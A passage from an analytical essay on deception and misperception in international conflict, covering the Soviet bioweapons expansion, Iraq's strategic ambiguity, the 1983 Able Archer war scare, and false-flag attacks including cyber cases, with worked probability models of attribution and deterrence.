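Zilinskas's 2016 account makes the wider claim look even weaker. He lists six factors behind the Soviet decision, none of them American disinformation. The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme to build on, and its large civilian biotechnology industry could hide a bigger programme. Leading scientists lobbied for the expansion. The armed forces wanted whatever new technology the West had. The General Staff thought such weapons might improve the military balance against the United States and China,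 and the programme seemed likely to stay secret.

In his telling, the most effective lobbyist was the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because the state backed the crank theories of Trofim Lysenko until 1964, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. According to a defector who had heard about it from friends, by late 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov had written to the Central Committee urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. His main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme.

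Their argument still depended on the false belief that the United States was doing the same, and the double agent was only one of many sources of that belief. Soviet security officers told weapons scientists in regular briefings that the American work was continuing. Military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities, which helped win funds for new arms. In November 1970 an American army journal ran an article about weapons that would attack only certain races. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have had official approval, and Soviet officers probably assumed the American one did too.

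There was even some truth in the suspicion. Before 1969 the U.S. Army had placed 288 contracts for biological weapons work with 73 universities and colleges and another 440 with 181 companies. To a suspicious reader, closing the army's laboratories proved little, since the work might have moved elsewhere. When the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Wellerstein adds that Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating because that was what they would have done.

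Soviet leaders may already have been well above the threshold in the arming example. If they thought it 80 percent likely that the Americans were cheating, a planted report that raised this to 90 percent would have changed no decision. It would have mattered only if some influential officials were still undecided, and there is a hint that some were. A faction in the defence ministry thought biological weapons ineffective and, given Soviet nuclear strength, unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case, because the Americans had given up the weapons for lack of military usefulness. Reports that the Americans had not really stopped would have undercut these sceptics, whoever supplied them. This is the best argument that the double agent did some harm, but it rests on plausibility, because nobody has produced a Soviet document showing that his reports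 changed anyone's mind.

The case easily passes the first check, since American officials meant to create a false belief. It passes the second only in part, because the Soviets held that belief but had mostly held it already. On the third and fourth, the expansion would most likely have happened anyway, though it might have involved less anthrax.

The affair also shows how hard it is to take back a false threat. Wellerstein asks how a government withdraws disinformation, and who would believe an admission that it had made up part of the enemy's intelligence. The Americans just stopped sending the messages. According to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence never found the site of the supposed secret work in the United States, up to 1992. It seems not to have concluded that there was none. The British had the same trouble when they tried to discredit one of their own double agents.

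### Iraq's useful doubt

Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s. He seems to have kept the outside world guessing in both periods, as Baliga and Sjöström (2008) point out in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, a game-theoretic study. When he told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, someone suggested removing all doubt. He refused because he thought the news would embolden his enemies to attack. In March 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq, largely on the grounds that it had such weapons.

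Baliga and Sjöström show why the refusal might not have been foolish. In their model, a small power can pay to develop advanced weapons, though the attempt may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and a big power decides whether to attack. Only the big power knows its gain from attacking, *a*, which can be negative. It loses an extra amount, *c*, if it attacks an armed country. It also loses something if it leaves an armed country alone: a little if the government there is ordinary, and a lot if it is the kind that might give weapons to terrorists. Baliga and Sjöström call the second kind "crazy", though they do not mean irrational. Inspectors can find weapons but cannot tell which kind of government owns them.

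Suppose *c* is 60, and the big power loses 10 by leaving an ordinary armed government alone and 80 by leaving a reckless one alone. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions. If the big power thinks one government in ten is reckless, its average loss from leaving an armed one alone is 17. It will attack a country it knows to be armed only if *a* is above 60 − 17 = 43, and one it knows to be unarmed whenever *a* is above 0. Weapons therefore deter any big power with an *a* between 0 and 43, known in the model as an opportunist. Hawks, with an *a* above 43, attack whether or not the country is armed, and doves, with an *a* below 0, attack in neither case.

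Showing real weapons can still be a mistake. If the display convinces the big power that the government is reckless, the big power will attack whenever *a* is above 60 − 80 = −20, a range that includes some doves. Even an armed country therefore has a reason to keep quiet. Baliga and Sjöström cite Israel, whose silence about its nuclear weapons may deter its enemies without inviting sanctions or an arms race.

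Armed countries sometimes keep quiet, so an unarmed country that keeps quiet can pass for one of them. Suppose the big power sees a 20 percent chance that the country is armed and ordinary, a 5 percent chance that it is armed and reckless, and a 75 percent chance that it is unarmed. An attack then adds an expected loss of 0.25 × 60 = 15 and removes an expected danger of 0.2 × 10 + 0.05 × 80 = 6, so the big power attacks only if *a* is above 9. A big power with an *a* of 5 would invade if inspectors found no weapons, but it stays at home because it is unsure whether the country is armed.

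Doubt about whether a country is armed can even help the big power, because a weak country has less reason to arm if it can hide its weakness. For a middle range of weapons costs, Baliga and Sjöström find that every type of big power is better off without inspections. This goes against the usual view, reflected in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that inspections promote peace. The difficulty is Fearon's second one, that a big power cannot credibly promise not to attack a country that inspections have shown to be defenceless.

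The small power also cannot learn much from friendly words. In one equilibrium of the model, the big power sends either a tough message, which in effect demands inspections, or a conciliatory one. Opportunists send the tough message because they need the information. Doves send the conciliatory one, and so do hawks, who have already decided to attack and want the victim to be unarmed when they do.

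Doubt does not deter every attacker that known weapons would. A big power with an *a* of 20 attacks under the doubt described above, since 20 is more than 9, though it would have held back from a country it knew to be armed. Such attacks can make ambiguity bad for a small power that really has the weapons. Ambiguity would not have exposed an unarmed Iraq to more of these attacks, because an opportunist would also have attacked an openly unarmed Iraq.

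Doubt about whether a country is armed can bring on an attack that honesty would have prevented only if the big power is a frightened dove, one that would leave an unarmed country alone but might attack out of fear. Baliga and Sjöström assume that an armed government is, on average, better left alone. But suppose the big power comes to see a 50 percent chance that the country is armed and reckless and a 10 percent chance that it is armed and ordinary. The expected extra loss from attacking is then 0.6 × 60 = 36, and the expected harm prevented is 0.5 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 41. The big power therefore attacks whenever *a*, its net gain from attacking an unarmed country, is above −5. If its *a* is −3, it would have left an openly unarmed country in peace, and it goes to war only because of the doubt. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders spoke of this danger, a hostile government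 that might hand its weapons to terrorists.

Most accounts hold that Saddam was thinking mainly of Iran, which had fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models a country in that position, with one adversary inclined to attack if the country is weak and another inclined to attack first if it is becoming strong. Hummel finds that ambiguity can be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

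The range of beliefs that keeps a bluffer safe can be narrow. Suppose Iran would attack if it put the chance of Iraqi weapons below 30 percent, and the United States would attack if it put the chance above 60 percent. At a shared estimate of 45 percent, Iraq is safe from both. If a shock lowers the American limit to 20 percent, no shared estimate is safe. Saddam would then have had to tell the Americans one thing and the Iranians another, and he could not easily have shown inspectors' reports to only one of them.

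The ambiguity also confused Saddam's own side. If he had to tell his inner circle that the weapons were gone, some of the most powerful people in Iraq had presumably been unsure. Many lower-ranking officers had less chance of finding out. Such an officer could have sincerely told a foreign spy that Iraq was armed. Several such reports would have looked like independent confirmation, though they all stemmed from Saddam's silence.

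Iraq is a mixed case on the four checks. Saddam did want his enemies to believe, or at least suspect, something false, though he encouraged this more by refusing to dispel the suspicion than by lying. In December 2002 Iraq officially declared that it had no such weapons, which was true. The American government did not believe the declaration, much as Jervis thought the British cabinet would not have believed the czar's telegrams. The belief was real, but it had other sources. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden weapons from inspectors in the 1990s, so Washington would have been suspicious of even a fairly open Iraq.

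Opinions differ most on the fourth check. Saddam's ambiguity led to his downfall if the Bush administration was a frightened dove in the model's sense, but it made no difference if the administration was a hawk, because a hawk would have invaded whatever he revealed. United Nations inspectors were back in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the invasion and found no stockpiles. In the model, that would have settled the matter because everyone trusts the inspectors, but in 2003 American officials took the lack of finds as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well.

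## Did a NATO exercise nearly start a nuclear war in 1983?

In November 1983 NATO staff officers spent five days rehearsing a nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland prepared for a real one by arming aircraft. NATO ran an Able Archer every year, knew that Soviet intelligence listened in, and had no plan to attack. The exercise was therefore not a deception, and the case fails the first of the four checks because nobody intended to create a false belief.

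The episode still matters because armies do use exercises as cover for attacks. In the summer of 1968 the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, held several exercises in and around Czechoslovakia and then invaded it. Egypt passed off its build-up on the Suez Canal in October 1973 as an annual exercise. Israel had called up reservists that spring over a similar scare that came to nothing, which probably helped the deception. Russia sent troops to Belarus for joint exercises in February 2022 and sent them into Ukraine days later. Such cases give other governments a reason to distrust genuine exercises.

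*The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret review by a panel of outside advisers, concluded that Soviet officers had more reason than most to expect an attack disguised as an exercise, because their own war plans included the same deception. When the Warsaw Pact practised defending itself against a surprise attack, the imaginary NATO forces always started from a large training manoeuvre.

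Suppose a Soviet officer puts the chance of a NATO attack in a given year at 1 percent, and thinks it 80 percent likely that an attacker would use the five-day autumn exercise as cover. The exercise happens every year, so he learns nothing new about NATO's intentions when it starts. But those five days carry 0.8 percentage points of the year's risk, and the remaining 0.2 points are spread over the other 360 days, so an attack is almost 300 times as likely during the exercise as in an ordinary five days. He can sensibly put aircraft on alert while thinking it more than 99 percent likely that nothing will happen, so an alert alone doesn't show that anyone expected war.

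### What NATO rehearsed

Able Archer 83 ran from 7 to 11 November and involved headquarters, not troops in the field. The National Security Archive (2013), a private research group in Washington that seeks the release of secret papers, published a summary of the exercise by NATO's military headquarters. In the scenario, an enemy called Orange invades on 4 November and soon uses chemical weapons everywhere. On 8 November NATO's commander asks permission to fire a limited number of nuclear weapons at fixed targets. Small groups playing the political leaders agree that evening, and the imaginary weapons land the next morning. Orange keeps attacking, so NATO fires again on 11 November, when the exercise ends on schedule.

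Some features of the 1983 exercise were new. NATO tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Messages sent before the exercise moved forces on paper from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier scenarios had kept them at general alert throughout. Staff moved to an alternate war headquarters, where they wore helmets and gas masks, and some mistakenly called bomber flights "strikes", a word that suggested nuclear attack. According to the National Security Archive (2015), some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

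Other details make the exercise look less alarming. It had less nuclear play than in earlier years because the scenario began at a lower level of crisis. Kaplan (2021), in the Slate article *Apocalypse Averted*, counts an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe as part of Able Archer. That airlift, carried out under radio silence, belonged to Autumn Forge, the much larger series of exercises that Able Archer concluded. Soviet observers may not have cared about the distinction, since they saw one long series of exercises that ended in a simulated nuclear war.

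### Mock attacks and a shot-down airliner

The United States did try to unsettle Moscow in those years, by other means. The National Security Archive (2018) describes American warships sailing close to Soviet waters and launching aircraft that flew at the border and turned back at the last minute. In April and May 1983, three carrier groups, 40 ships in all, simulated all-out war in the Pacific, and Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on the island of Zeleny. The State Department rejected the Soviet protest, saying the United States did not regard the island as Soviet. According to an official National Security Agency history, the probes "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did."

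These flights come much closer to deception than Able Archer does, since they imitated attacks that Washington did not intend to make. If their purpose was to make the Soviet Union more cautious, they partly had the opposite effect. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, ordered his forces to shoot down any aircraft that crossed the border again. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people aboard. The head of KGB foreign intelligence said privately that everything had pointed to a spy plane. The flights probably made Soviet air defence crews more nervous, but an unidentified aircraft in prohibited airspace would have alarmed them in any year.

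### How RYAN fed on its own reports

In 1981, while he still ran the KGB, Andropov told its officers that their main objective was to spot any preparations for a nuclear strike. The effort became known as RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". It grew more urgent as NATO prepared to put new American missiles in West Germany at the end of 1983. The United States gave the range of the Pershing II as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow. Soviet specialists put it at 2,500 and feared that the missile could kill their leaders within minutes.

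In February 1983 Moscow sent KGB stations in NATO countries a directive with 20 tasks. Some made sense, such as watching missile depots and the officials who would decide on nuclear use. Others, such as checking blood banks and the activities of church leaders, would have provided very poor evidence of an attack. Moscow warned that a strike might come disguised as manoeuvres. It also required a report every two weeks even if there was nothing new, which it had never demanded of its stations before.

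A long list of warning signs produces alarms by chance. If a station watches 20 signs, and each has a one-in-ten chance of looking unusual in any fortnight for an innocent reason, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. With a dozen such stations reporting, headquarters will receive something suspicious almost every fortnight. An analyst who allowed for this would discount most of these alarms, but the reports made that hard.

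The Board found that the London station sent ambiguous information without clarification and, as was customary, without naming specific sources. In March 1984 a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise reached Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Headquarters praised the station for passing on news of a local campaign for blood donors. Most of the London officers doubted the whole idea but sent what Moscow wanted.

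These examples date from after Able Archer, so they show how the cycle worked but not how strong it was in November 1983. Some evidence predates the exercise. Two London officers had already complained to their chief that Moscow was wrong about American intentions, and thought their own alarmist reports might be partly to blame. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who secretly worked for the British, later said much the same about reports from the summer of 1983.

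### The alert and General Perroots

In 2021 the State Department released a 1989 memo by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who had been intelligence chief of the U.S. Air Forces in Europe during the exercise. It appears in an *Editorial Note* by the department's historians. Together with the Board's review, the memo gives most of what is publicly known about the Soviet reaction:

- From the evening of 2 November, fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany manned their command posts around the clock. They had orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' notice. If every regiment did so, that made at least 108 aircraft.
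- The 4th Air Army in Poland went on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", on the order of the head of the Soviet air forces.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.
- From 4 to 10 November the units stopped flying, except on intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
- The Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than during earlier Able Archers.
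- On 8 or 9 November Moscow asked KGB stations in Western Europe to report on an increased alert at American bases. There was no such alert, though Perroots recalled that several bases were practising the preparation of combat aircraft at the time.

The Soviet forces returned to normal by 11 November. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, later said that some missile units had also gone on combat alert. American warning systems detected no such alert, but they rarely detected the mobile missiles involved.

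Perroots remembered the exercise as starting on 3 November, and some historians have put the start on the 2nd. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter first printed in the journal *Survival*, uses an Air Force report written at the time to show that it started later, so the Soviet alert began five days before the exercise. Soviet intelligence apparently expected Able Archer some time between 3 and 11 November, and the air forces went on alert just before the earliest likely date. The alert looks more like a planned precaution than a panicked response to gas masks and loose talk of strikes, which came later.

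Perroots learned of the alert in East Germany on the morning of 5 November. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces, which until then had gone on alert only on paper. Perroots advised him to wait because the evidence did not justify an increase. Kaplan credits Perroots with interpreting the Soviet moves correctly and stopping a possibly deadly escalation, but Perroots claimed less in his memo. He did tell Minter that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer, but he did not yet know about the nuclear preparations in Poland, which a report described only on 2 December. He wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given if he had known.

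The Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". If Minter had armed his aircraft, Soviet observers would have seen real preparations during an exercise that some of them already distrusted, and their response might well have alarmed NATO. This was the most dangerous moment in the episode, and it was dangerous even if neither side had decided to attack.

### How frightened was Moscow?

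After more than 75 interviews and a review of hundreds of documents, the Board had "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. It admitted that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge, and that American intelligence had seen no large-scale mobilisation. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive argued in his book *Able Archer 83* that the exercise was a dangerous near miss. The National Security Archive (2016) presented the book on its website along with some of the documents behind it.

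Eight days after the exercise ended, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for attack. That might have been propaganda against the new missiles. The Soviet General Staff repeated the point in a confidential journal in February 1984. This is better evidence because the journal was not meant for foreign readers, but a Soviet author would have quoted the minister whether or not they believed him.

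Several historians, among them Vojtech Mastny, Mark Kramer and Gordon Barrass, reject the idea of a near miss. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues from East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet archives that no Soviet leader thought the exercise concealed an attack or considered striking first. In his account, RYAN was still a research project, "nowhere near operational" in November 1983. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, finds this persuasive and cites Miles's point that Warsaw Pact observers watched such exercises every year and were not surprised by the details of this one.

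Miles also quotes Andropov telling the East German security minister in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and that they wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. The translation published by the National Security Archive has one more sentence, "Maybe I am wrong." The remark is good evidence that Andropov did not expect an attack in 1981, but weak evidence of what he expected in November 1983, when the new missiles were about to arrive and he was gravely ill.

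The evidence on RYAN is also mixed. In October 1983 the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that some stations had a few assignments on which they had to report every two weeks. This confirms the directive that Gordievsky had smuggled out, but "a few assignments" does not suggest that the KGB expected war soon. Wolf worried about being deceived by false signs. Gordievsky knew nothing of the air force alert, which could have happened without RYAN. Even if the evidence on RYAN were entirely discredited, the alert would still need explaining.

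Soviet officers interviewed later mostly described tension without any expectation of attack. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev did not remember Able Archer by name. He considered Autumn Forge one of the most dangerous NATO exercises but felt no immediate threat of war. Another General Staff officer could recall no tenser time since the Cuban missile crisis but did not fear imminent war either. Yesin said they knew that NATO was holding an exercise but could not entirely rule out a strike. Some of these memories are decades old, and professional soldiers may be reluctant to admit to panic.

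Senior Western participants interviewed in 2006 recalled no scare, but their recollections are weak evidence that there was none. According to a second set of papers from the National Security Archive (2013), the United States had removed every reference to the Soviet reaction from the 1984 intelligence estimate it gave its NATO allies.

In that estimate, American analysts took the Soviet talk of war for propaganda. They had good grounds for suspicion, because Moscow was campaigning against the new missiles and gained from frightening Western voters. But William Casey, the director of the CIA, told President Reagan in June 1984 that bluster should cost little, while the Soviet military measures were expensive and included keeping army trucks away from the harvest. The Board added that the Soviets had tried to hide many of their steps during Able Archer, which makes no sense if they meant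 to frighten the other side. Some analysts replied that Moscow meant other activities to be noticed. By issuing so much propaganda about war, the Soviet government had made its real worries harder to believe.

The evidence suggests that Soviet commanders treated an attack as unlikely but possible and took unusually serious precautions. It does not show that anyone in the Kremlin was close to ordering a strike. Even the National Security Archive, which thinks the risk was real, says there is no evidence that a launch was imminent. The exercise probably did not nearly start a nuclear war, but it created conditions in which a mistake would have been very dangerous.

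The scare may have mattered more in Washington. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. Kaplan thinks the scare helped to end the Cold War. But Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said in 1988 that the president had long planned to build up American strength before negotiating, and that the scare had not changed his policy.

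### The missing documents

The Politburo minutes now open to researchers do not mention the exercise. This is only weak evidence that Soviet leaders were not alarmed, because Andropov governed from a hospital bed that autumn and made his main decisions there. Notes of his hospital meetings, if anyone took them, would be the best evidence of what he believed.

The order that put the air units on alert and the General Staff papers behind it would help almost as much. An American estimate reports that the Soviets declared a threat of possible aggression. That could have been a sincere warning or the invented premise of a counter-exercise, and the planning papers should show which. Records of what the KGB told the leadership in the first week of November, as opposed to what its stations told the KGB, would also help. On the American side, the published texts still omit several of the Soviet measures,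 and the CIA has withheld more than 400 pages of annexes to a later estimate that may discuss the episode.

### Giving notice of exercises

Perroots suggested moving Able Archer away from 7 November, a Soviet holiday. Soviet aircraft stayed on the ground that day anyway, so American analysts could not easily tell whether they were grounded for the holiday or in preparation for war.

In September 1986, thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, made a broader agreement in Stockholm. They undertook to announce military activities involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks 42 days in advance, invite observers to the larger ones, and accept a limited number of inspections at short notice. The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and revised several times, later lowered the threshold for announcements to 9,000 troops. A government can still announce an exercise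 and attack anyway, but foreign inspectors can check whether its announcement is true.

They would have covered the big manoeuvres of Autumn Forge, but not Able Archer, which put almost no troops in the field. A separate 1989 agreement between Washington and Moscow required two weeks' notice of one major strategic exercise a year, but only if it included heavy bombers. Neither rule would have required notice of Able Archer, the exercise that most alarmed the Soviet air forces, although Soviet intelligence knew roughly when it was coming.

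Governments can also get around the Vienna rules. A state can hold a snap drill, which needs no advance notice if the troops have had none, or declare a troop number just under a threshold. Russia declared 12,700 troops for its Zapad exercise of 2017, a few hundred short of the number that would have required it to invite observers, and Western governments thought the true figure was several times higher. In February 2022 Russia maintained that its exercise in Belarus was too small to need notice. Ukraine used the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activity to demand that Russia explain its build-up, but Russia did not answer. Russia invaded less than two weeks later, and in 2023 it stopped sending the yearly data on its forces that the document requires.

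## What happens when an attack is made to look like someone else's?

On 26 November 1939, seven shells landed in Mainila, a Soviet village near the Finnish border. The Soviet government blamed Finland, refused a Finnish offer of a neutral investigation, and invaded four days later. Finland's commander had already moved his guns out of range to prevent such an incident, and historians now think the Soviet security police staged the shelling. Three months earlier, Germany had staged about two dozen incidents to blame on Poland. In one, on the night of 31 August, SS men in Polish uniforms attacked a German radio station at Gleiwitz. Germany invaded Poland the next morning.

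Both governments wanted a war and needed an excuse for it. They lied to their own citizens and to other countries, so the invasion could go ahead whether or not many people believed the lie. In war games in 1938 and 1939, the Soviets had assumed that the war would begin with border incidents at Mainila. These false flags started the wars that both governments wanted, so they did not backfire.

A government that frames another country only to hide its own part in an attack has more to lose. If the deception works, the victim may strike the innocent country and start a war that the sponsor did not want. If it fails, the victim has two grievances against the sponsor, the attack and the attempt to frame someone else.

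### The Lavon Affair

In 1954 Israel feared that Britain would give up its military base on the Suez Canal and that the United States would sell arms to Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Israeli military intelligence ordered a small group of Egyptian Jews to bomb Western and Egyptian buildings. According to *The Lavon Affair* (Weiss, 2013), the planners hoped that the Muslim Brotherhood or the communists would get the blame, and that Western governments would conclude that Nasser could not control his country.

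In July the group set off bombs in post offices, American libraries and cinemas without hurting anyone. Then a device went off in a saboteur's pocket as he approached another cinema. The Egyptians had apparently been tipped off and had a fire engine waiting there. The members all knew one another, so the police soon broke up the whole ring. Egypt hanged two of them, and two other prisoners killed themselves. That October Britain signed an agreement to leave the Suez base.

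The Israeli government then made matters worse by trying to keep the operation secret. Prime Minister Moshe Sharett, who had known nothing of it until it collapsed, told the public that the defendants had been falsely accused. Newspapers compared Egypt to Nazi Germany. After the hangings, Israelis demanded revenge for what they took to be the killing of innocent people. The defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, resigned over the affair, although later investigations suggested that his rivals had framed him. David Ben-Gurion replaced him, and eleven days after the resignation Israeli troops raided Gaza, then under Egyptian control, and killed almost 40 Egyptians.

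Weiss traces a chain of consequences from there. The raid convinced Nasser that he needed more weapons, and he bought them from Czechoslovakia with Soviet help. The United States and Britain punished him by withdrawing their support for the Aswan Dam. He responded by nationalising the Suez Canal, and in 1956 Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt. France then expanded the nuclear cooperation that helped Israel build the bomb.

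The later links are weaker than the early ones. Weiss himself thinks Israel would almost certainly have built the bomb anyway, though more slowly. Ben-Gurion and his army chief already believed that war with Egypt was likely and better fought soon. Israel had also been carrying out reprisal raids for other reasons, so the Gaza raid might have happened without the trial. Weiss admits that Israeli secrecy hampers every account, including his own. The affair probably made the raid easier to order by putting Ben-Gurion in charge of the ministry and angering the public.

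### Planted evidence in cyber attacks

Investigators usually attribute a cyber attack by comparing its internet addresses, code and methods with those of earlier attacks, and by asking who had a motive. An attacker can fake most of this evidence.

In April 2015 hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media pages. The Charlie Hebdo murders in Paris had happened three months earlier, and suspicion fell on jihadists. Within two months the security company FireEye had noticed that the CyberCaliphate's website shared internet infrastructure with APT28, a hacking group in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The French government officially blamed the GRU in April 2025. France was already bombing Islamic State in Iraq at the time of the hack, and there is no sign that it bombed more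 because of it.

The disguise was much more elaborate in February 2018, when a virus called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* reports that the virus also hit two hotels, a supplier of ski resort software and the French IT company Atos. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case study by a NATO-accredited research centre, reports that within days researchers had found features in the virus associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea.

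The most persuasive clue was the Rich header, a hidden record of how a file was built that Microsoft's programming tools leave in it. The header matched programs made by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* describes how the Russian security company's researchers first concluded that Lazarus was responsible. But the motive and some of the methods did not fit, so they checked each feature by hand and found that the header did not describe the program that contained it. On Securelist, the company's research site, they concluded that someone had deliberately copied the header from an older Lazarus program.

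The clue pointing to North Korea was almost too good, and a maxim of deception holds that a planted leak should not be too convenient. A month after the Olympics attack, Kaspersky published its finding that the clue was forged, though one of its researchers told reporters that "Attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible," according to The Japan Times' *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat* (2018). American prosecutors nevertheless charged six GRU officers with the attack in 2020. There was no known retaliation against North Korea, whose athletes had marched with South Korea's at the opening ceremony.

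Turla, another Russian group, went further and used a rival's real tools. In October 2019 British and American agencies announced that it had broken into an Iranian hacking operation and used Iranian programs to spy on organisations, mostly in the Middle East. Anyone who recognised the programs would have suspected Iran. Two years earlier, British analysts had made the opposite mistake, taking the programs for Russian because they found them alongside Turla's own. The trick came to light because some of the programs had been installed from addresses linked to Iran and later controlled from addresses linked to Turla. Turla may have wanted the ready-made access at least as much as the disguise. British officials said they knew of no public incident that anyone had wrongly blamed on Iran as a result.

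### Has anyone retaliated against the wrong party?

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts how the United States came close in 1998. While the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, intruders broke into American military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. Investigators blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in California and Israel. They apparently weren't trying to frame Iraq, but the timing made it an obvious suspect.

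Nobody knows how many governments have gone further and retaliated against the wrong party. Governments often retaliate secretly in cyberspace, and the target may take the retaliation for an unprovoked attack. A government that discovers its mistake has good reasons to keep quiet, and an undiscovered mistake is recorded as a correct attribution. The famous false flags are also the ones that investigators exposed, sometimes before anyone had decided how to respond. So the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. Outside cyberspace, similar doubts arise when false navigation signals steer a drone across a border.

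### How planted evidence protects the guilty

Suppose someone attacks a country's power grid, and the only suspects are X and Y. Based on past behaviour, the victim thinks there is a 70 percent chance that X did it and a 30 percent chance that Y did. X leaves its usual traces in 80 percent of its attacks, and investigators find those traces.

How strongly the traces point to X depends on how likely Y would be to plant them. The probability that X attacked and left the traces is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If Y would plant them with probability 0.1, the probability that Y attacked and planted them is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the victim should put the probability that X is guilty at 0.56/0.59, or about 0.95. If Y would plant them with probability 0.5, the 0.03 rises to 0.15, and the probability that X is guilty falls to 0.56/0.71, or about 0.79.

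If the victim retaliates only when it is at least 90 percent sure, it will retaliate in the first case but not in the second. When the planting probability is above about 0.21, X escapes punishment even if it is guilty and has left its traces everywhere. This can happen without Y fooling the victim, as long as the victim knows that Y often plants evidence. X may then attack more often, and the victim would not retaliate again until it thought X was responsible for about 85 percent of all attacks.

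A victim is most likely to retaliate against an innocent party when it underestimates how often attackers plant false traces. Suppose it thinks Y plants X's traces with probability 0.1, but the true figure is 0.5. Of every 100 attacks, 71 will show X's traces, and Y will have carried out 15 of those. The victim will retaliate against X all 71 times, expecting to be wrong about once in 20 times, but it will actually be wrong about once in five.

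### When better detection makes things worse

In the example above, the probabilities of attack are fixed, but Baliga and colleagues let the attackers and the defender respond to each other. In their model, at most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal, which may show an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or point to the wrong attacker. Iran missed a real attack when the Stuxnet worm damaged its centrifuges, and blamed the damage on faulty parts and bad engineering.

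In the model, a defender gains *y*, which is less than 1, from retaliating, but loses 1 if it hits an innocent party, for a net loss of 1 − *y*. It therefore retaliates only when the probability that its target is guilty is above 1 − *y*. The victim who needs to be 90 percent sure has a *y* of 0.1. An attacker also loses 1 if it suffers retaliation, so it strikes if its gain is greater than the amount striking adds to its chance of retaliation.

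Uncertainty about who launched an attack links otherwise unrelated attackers. If X becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects X more and Y less after any attack. Y then has less to fear and attacks more often. Baliga and colleagues use this reasoning to criticise the 2018 American defence strategy for its focus on China and Russia. If Washington ignores other attackers, they will attack more, which gives China and Russia more cover.

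The model also predicts that an attacker using a false flag will prefer to imitate a country that attacks often, because people readily believe that it has attacked again. The attacker will also prefer a country whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a signal pointing to such a country is especially convincing. North Korea, notorious for hacking Sony Pictures, was therefore a natural choice for the GRU in 2018.

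Some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence in the model. These include reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks, provided the defender correctly identifies who launched the additional ones. Missing an attack altogether is also better for deterrence than detecting it but suspecting the wrong party.

Detecting more attacks can do harm if the newly detected ones are hard to tell apart. In an example from the paper, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia, and each has a one-in-three chance of getting an opportunity to attack. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. It detects two-thirds of the attacks from each country. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, but so do half of the Saudi ones, and only Saudi attacks look Saudi.

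At first, Israel uses four-fifths of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses half. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli with probability 16/21, or about 76 percent, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate. Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is no longer certain to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which then attacks at every opportunity. This makes Iran less sure about attacks that look Israeli, so it stops retaliating against Israel as well. Both countries now attack whenever they can, and Iran never responds. The better sensors have raised the chance of an attack in any round from 43 to 67 percent.

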